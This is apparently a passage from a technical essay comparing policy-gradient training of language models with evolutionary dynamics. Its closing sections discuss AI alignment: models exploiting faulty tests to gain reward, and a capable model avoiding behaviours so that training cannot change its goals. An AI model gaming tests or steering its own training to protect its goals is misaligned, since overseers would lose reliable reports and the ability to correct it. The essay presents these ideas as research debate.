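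$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Biologists use the same equation for a population in which type i has share p<sub>i</sub> and reproduces at rate r<sub>i</sub>. A type's share grows if it reproduces faster than average and shrinks if it reproduces more slowly.

The plain policy gradient doesn't quite produce replicator dynamics. It changes each logit at the rate p<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> − r̄), and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that the extra factor p<sub>i</sub> slows the growth of rare actions. The natural policy gradient removes this factor.

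Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO in these terms. They group the answers to a problem into recurring methods and follow the average update. Plain GRPO keeps the extra factor. To obtain the replicator equation, they assume that each update finds the policy with the highest expected advantage, minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the current policy. The solution is

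$$p_i^{+}=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta A_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta A_j}}$$

which follows the replicator equation when η is small, with advantages in place of rewards. The usual KL penalty in GRPO measures the distance from the base model instead, so real training matches the equation only loosely.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, using a checker to which they had deliberately added errors. As they predicted, accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it accepted incorrect ones more often. This is weak evidence for the replicator equation in particular, because any method that increases the average reward would switch from improving accuracy to reducing it at the same point.

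The analogy also extends to chance. With G rollouts per problem, sampling adds random changes to the shares, of typical size proportional to 1/√G. Rad and colleagues show that these changes have the same form as genetic drift, so the number of rollouts corresponds roughly to population size. But drift can eliminate a gene completely, whereas a softmax policy can only make an answer rarer.

### How quickly a rare answer spreads

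With one right answer and one wrong one, the replicator equation takes a time of ln((1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>0</sub>) to raise the right answer's share from p<sub>0</sub> to one half. For small p<sub>0</sub> this is about log(1/p<sub>0</sub>), compared with about 1/p<sub>0</sub> for the plain softmax gradient. GRPO comes in between because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The equation that Rad and colleagues derive for it implies a time of about 2/√p<sub>0</sub>:

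| Starting share | Replicator equation | GRPO with unlimited rollouts | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 20 | 108 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 200 | 10,017 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2,000 | 1,000,027 |

Real groups are too small for GRPO to reach these speeds. At a share of 0.0001, the formula gives a successful rollout an advantage of 100, but a lone success in a group of 16 gets only 3.9. The time is then about 2,600 instead of 200.

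Natural selection therefore spreads something rare and useful much faster than a policy gradient does. A genotype with a 1% advantage goes from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations. At the rate of a softmax policy gradient, it would take about 100 million.

The difference also matters when the rewards change. Hennes and colleagues simulated a game in which the learner wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The softmax learner was slow to switch because by then it rarely chose tails, even though it was given the payoff of every action in each round. With a useless third action added, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, an algorithm that follows a step-by-step version of the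 replicator equation. A skill that early training has made rare may likewise return slowly once it is rewarded.

Switching to the replicator equation doesn't remove the plateau for a learner that relies on samples. To follow the equation on average, the learner has to divide each sampled reward by the probability of the answer, so an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has its reward multiplied by 10,000. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the softmax gradient but not in the replicator-style update, which is therefore noisier. If the successful answer is that rare, a learner with 16 rollouts per step also still takes 625 steps on average to reach its first success. In a population of a million organisms, a type with the same share already has 100 members, and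 all of them can reproduce at the same time.

### Which of two equally good answers wins

Two answers with the same reward r keep the same ratio of probabilities under the replicator equation, but not generally under the plain policy gradient, where the gap between their logits changes at the rate (p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>)(r − r̄). Here p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub> are their probabilities and r̄ is the average reward. As long as r is above r̄, the more probable answer becomes even more probable relative to the other.

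Suppose a policy gives one right answer a probability of 2%, another right answer 1% and a wrong answer 97%. By the time the exact gradient has raised the success rate to 50%, the ratio between the two right answers has gone from 2:1 to 6:1. At a success rate of 99%, the ratio is 50:1. The replicator equation would keep it at 2:1. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed of learning but not the path the policy follows.

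Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this happens for any mixture of fixed policies whose weights follow the softmax gradient. Rad and colleagues find the same for GRPO, where the correct method with the largest initial share eventually takes over. Training can therefore be path dependent even when the landscape has a clear slope and no valleys or ruggedness. In biology, by contrast, only chance changes the ratio of two equally fit types.

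Sampling can create such a lead even if neither answer starts with one. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes this for diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in masked words. Several sequences of steps can produce the same text and earn the same reward. If the model happens to sample one sequence slightly more often, that sequence gets more positive updates and becomes even more common.

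However, the rule poorly predicts how methods that share parameters behave. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with three solution formats, the larger model converged on the format that was rarest at the start.

### Shared parameters

The replicator equation gives every answer its own logit, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. If y′ is any answer to any problem, exact gradient training on problem x changes its probability at the rate

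$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(y'\mid x')=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,A(y)\,\big\langle\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x),\,\nabla\ln\pi(y'\mid x')\big\rangle$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much a change that favours y also favours y′. If the two answers rely on similar features of the network, success with y makes y′ more likely, even if the model has never tried y′. This is how training on small graphs taught Prakash and Buvanesh's model to search large ones.

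The effect can also be harmful. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to behave like an even mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they carried the label A and refused if they carried the label B, and Bob did the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model almost always answered as Alice. Training only on questions labelled B selected Bob instead. The same happened in three other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately built in this link between the labels, so the experiment shows that such side effects are possible but not how common they are.

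Selection for one trait can change another when the same genes affect both. Reinforcement learning in a language model is partly similar, since training on one problem can change how the model handles others. The scale is larger in a language model, because its parameters can connect problems that look unrelated and one batch of training contains many problems whose effects add up.

Shared parameters can create valleys, as with checking and revising, but can also remove them. If a skill lowers the reward on some problems, practice on others can improve it until it no longer does, so the model never has to cross the valley.

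### Direction, blind mutation and a single lineage

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas a policy gradient method calculates how to change each parameter to make successful answers more likely. In a network with 7 billion parameters, a random change has only about 1/84,000 of its length in the direction of the gradient, so following the gradient takes far less trial and error than making random changes. But this guidance is available only after the model has sampled answers with different rewards. Until then, the model has to find a better answer by trial and error, though a pretrained model's attempts are far better informed than random mutations.

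Gradient guidance is a disadvantage at a valley, because an accurate gradient always leads away from the unfit intermediates that blind mutation keeps producing. A large population can cross through those intermediates by stochastic tunnelling. Most training runs also have only one current network, so there is no minority that could cross while the rest stay on the old peak. Variety in the policy's answers can sometimes make up for this, but not when the network would have to get worse before it could produce the better behaviour at all.

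Evolution strategies (ES) use a population, but only within a single update. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared ES with a slope-following method on several artificial two-parameter landscapes. One landscape had a band of zero reward with higher reward beyond it. The slope-following method stopped at the edge of the band, but ES with wide perturbations crossed it because some of its samples landed on the far side. Momentum, which keeps a learner moving in its previous direction, also carried the slope-following method across. However, momentum also carried it across in a second landscape where crossing brought no benefit, and ES did not cross there.

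The results reversed on a ridge that narrowed as it rose. The slope-following method climbed the whole ridge, while ES with wide perturbations stopped partway because too many of its samples fell off the sides. Smoothing by action noise has the same trade-off.

### Progress when every variant is worse

The first evolution strategy, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Under that rule, a parent that beats all its offspring never changes. Dailey and colleagues found that modern evolution strategies keep improving language models even when the parent beats all its offspring.

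Suppose a parent scores 80, and two copies with opposite changes score 78 and 74. Curvature lowers both copies' scores by 4 points, while the slope adds 2 points to the first and subtracts 2 from the second. Selection of the fittest keeps the parent. ES standardises the scores, which removes the loss the copies share, and moves the parent towards the first copy and away from the second. If the parent moves a tenth of the distance to the first copy, the slope adds 0.2 points and curvature subtracts only 0.04, because curvature losses grow with the square of the distance, so the parent then scores 80.16.

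Dailey and colleagues also measured how the gain from a single update changed with the number of copies. The gain rose at first and then levelled off at around 30 copies, although the update kept getting shorter. A short step towards the best copy alone also helps, so part of the advantage comes from taking a much smaller step than the one tested, and the rest comes from averaging. An organism carries its whole mutation, so it can neither take a smaller step nor average its mutation with others.

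Natural selection is therefore a misleading guide to when training will stop. A population in which every mutant is less fit is effectively at a peak under selection, but a network whose mutants all perform worse may still be on a slope that training can climb.

### Slow evolution without valleys

Evolution can also fail to reach a peak when no valley blocks the way. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019) summarises an argument for this that the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev published the same year. He argues that on some landscapes, a population in an unchanging environment could keep improving for an astronomically long time without reaching even a local peak. In a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This is compatible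 with Kaznatcheev's argument but doesn't show that the bacteria face such a landscape.

Some of these landscapes have a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. According to *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024), such a landscape with n genes always has an uphill path that reaches the peak in at most n mutations. But it can also have far longer uphill paths. In the Klee–Minty cube, a classic construction, one uphill path visits all 2<sup>n</sup> genotypes. With 30 genes, this path takes more than a billion steps, though another takes at most 30. Researchers have built single-peaked landscapes on which a population takes exponentially long to reach the peak even if it always adopts the fittest available mutant.

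On other landscapes, no short path exists. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs a chain of eight-gene groups in which each group interacts only with its neighbours, and every uphill path from one starting genotype is exponentially long. By contrast, *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) proves that uphill paths are much shorter if each gene has two forms, genes interact only in pairs, and these interactions form a tree, which is a network without loops. With n genes, no uphill path then has more than about n<sup>2</sup>/2 steps, and the limit for 100 genes is 5,050.

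Always choosing the mutation that improves fitness most can slow the climb to a peak. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe a class of landscapes on which this greedy choice can take exponentially long to reach the peak, while choosing an improving mutation at random reaches it quickly.

The closest match in reinforcement learning is the chain of states that Li and colleagues constructed, where softmax training also takes exponential time without a valley. Both the chain and Kaznatcheev's landscapes are worst cases, in which a learner can improve at every step and still appear stuck over any realistic length of time. Kaznatcheev's populations are slow because they have too many steps to take, while the softmax learner is slow because its reward landscape is almost flat. His theorems also don't carry over directly, because they assume one mutation at a time and a gradient step changes every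 parameter at once.

### From a reward to a model's goals

Researchers in AI alignment disagree about whether the reward is enough to predict what a trained model will aim for. Suppose a model learns to program, and 2% of the automatic tests wrongly reject correct code. A model that tries to write correct programs will fail those tests. A model that tries to score as highly as possible can work out what the faulty tests accept and earn up to 0.02 more reward on average. One side concludes that, once a model understands its situation well enough, training will tend to favour the second kind of model because it gets more reward.

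This argument assumes that reward rises along the route from the models that training passes through to the one that pursues reward, and that it rises steeply enough to matter within a training run. The second condition can be hard to meet. Suppose pursuing reward is a separate behaviour with a starting share of one in a million and an advantage of 0.02. The replicator equation raises that share to one half in about 690 units of time, while the plain softmax gradient takes about 50 million.

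The other side replies that training makes small changes to the current model and reinforces only what that model has tried, so it never chooses from all possible models. It may not reach the model with the highest reward because the models near that one score much worse (a valley), or because the current model never produces the behaviour that would be rewarded (a plateau). Also, if the tests are all correct, a model whose goal is to solve the task and one whose goal is a high score behave identically in training. The landscape is then level between them, so the reward can't determine which one emerges.

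Defenders of the first view argue that a similar objection would wrongly predict that language models could never learn what words mean, since at first they have no grasp of meaning to reinforce. The analogy is imperfect because pretraining supplies the right next word for every example, so it doesn't face the same plateau. Their stronger reply is that flawed tests come up in ordinary training, so a model can be rewarded for exploiting them without exploring anything unusual. This requires that the model's normal attempts already exploit the flaws sometimes, and that small improvements at doing so earn more reward.

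A capable model might also influence which behaviours training can reach. If it expects that trying a behaviour would change its goals, it could avoid trying it, and the reward for that behaviour would never enter the gradient. The model can keep itself on a plateau this way, even if other behaviours would earn far more reward, when habits or values from earlier training guide its choices. If predicted reward guides them instead, the model would pursue the higher reward, because a model able to predict the effects of its training could also predict the reward.

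Training can make abandoned behaviours harder to recover. Evolution has recovered some lost traits but not others. Whales, for example, have regained the streamlined shape of fish but not gills. In a softmax policy, the probability of an abandoned behaviour never reaches zero, but the behaviour takes longer to recover as it becomes rarer. How much early training limits learning for later goals therefore depends on how rare the alternatives have become and whether related problems keep them in use.

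The experiment with Alice and Bob partly supports the second side. Alice won because of the reward, but her refusal to answer questions labelled B came entirely from the starting model. A reward for correct answers on A would have equally favoured a character who also answered B. But the experiment doesn't test the claim about capable models, because neither character understood or pursued the reward.

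### Whether evolution is evidence about AI

Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. Some researchers cite this as a warning that AI systems may develop goals other than the ones they were trained on. They also expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities like the rise of human civilisation, during which methods for controlling AI would stop working.

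Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects both inferences. Evolution adjusts genes, which build a brain that learns during its lifetime. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one step per generation. Death then erases almost everything the brain has learned. Once culture passed on even one part in 10,000 of this learning, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than through evolution alone. Pope argues that this caused the human leap, and that AI developers can't produce a similar one by preserving learning that was previously lost, because training adjusts the network itself.

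Pope makes a similar argument about goals. Each human brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system moved to a new setting. Differences between them therefore provide little evidence about how a single trained model will behave in new situations. Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that improve AI research.

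His case depends more on what each process searches over than on how rugged the landscape is. Evolution searches over genes, which set up a learning process that takes years to produce behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches over parameters that produce behaviour directly, and it corrects that behaviour at every update. His case is therefore weaker if much of a model's behaviour comes from learning after training has set its parameters.

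That possibility came up a few weeks later in answers to a LessWrong question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), though the answers don't address Pope's essay directly. Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution might be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn). Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mainly produces a learning algorithm, but thought it still illustrates the more modest point that a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. He added that other examples would illustrate this equally well. His point requires only that several goals can earn similar rewards in training, or that the goal matching the reward is hard to reach.

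If, as Steiner suggests, training shapes how a model learns during a long task, a small change to its parameters could alter what it learns early on and everything it does afterwards. The reward landscape could then be rugged, with the reward as sensitive to small parameter changes as it was for the walking robots, where one misstep decided the rest of the rollout.
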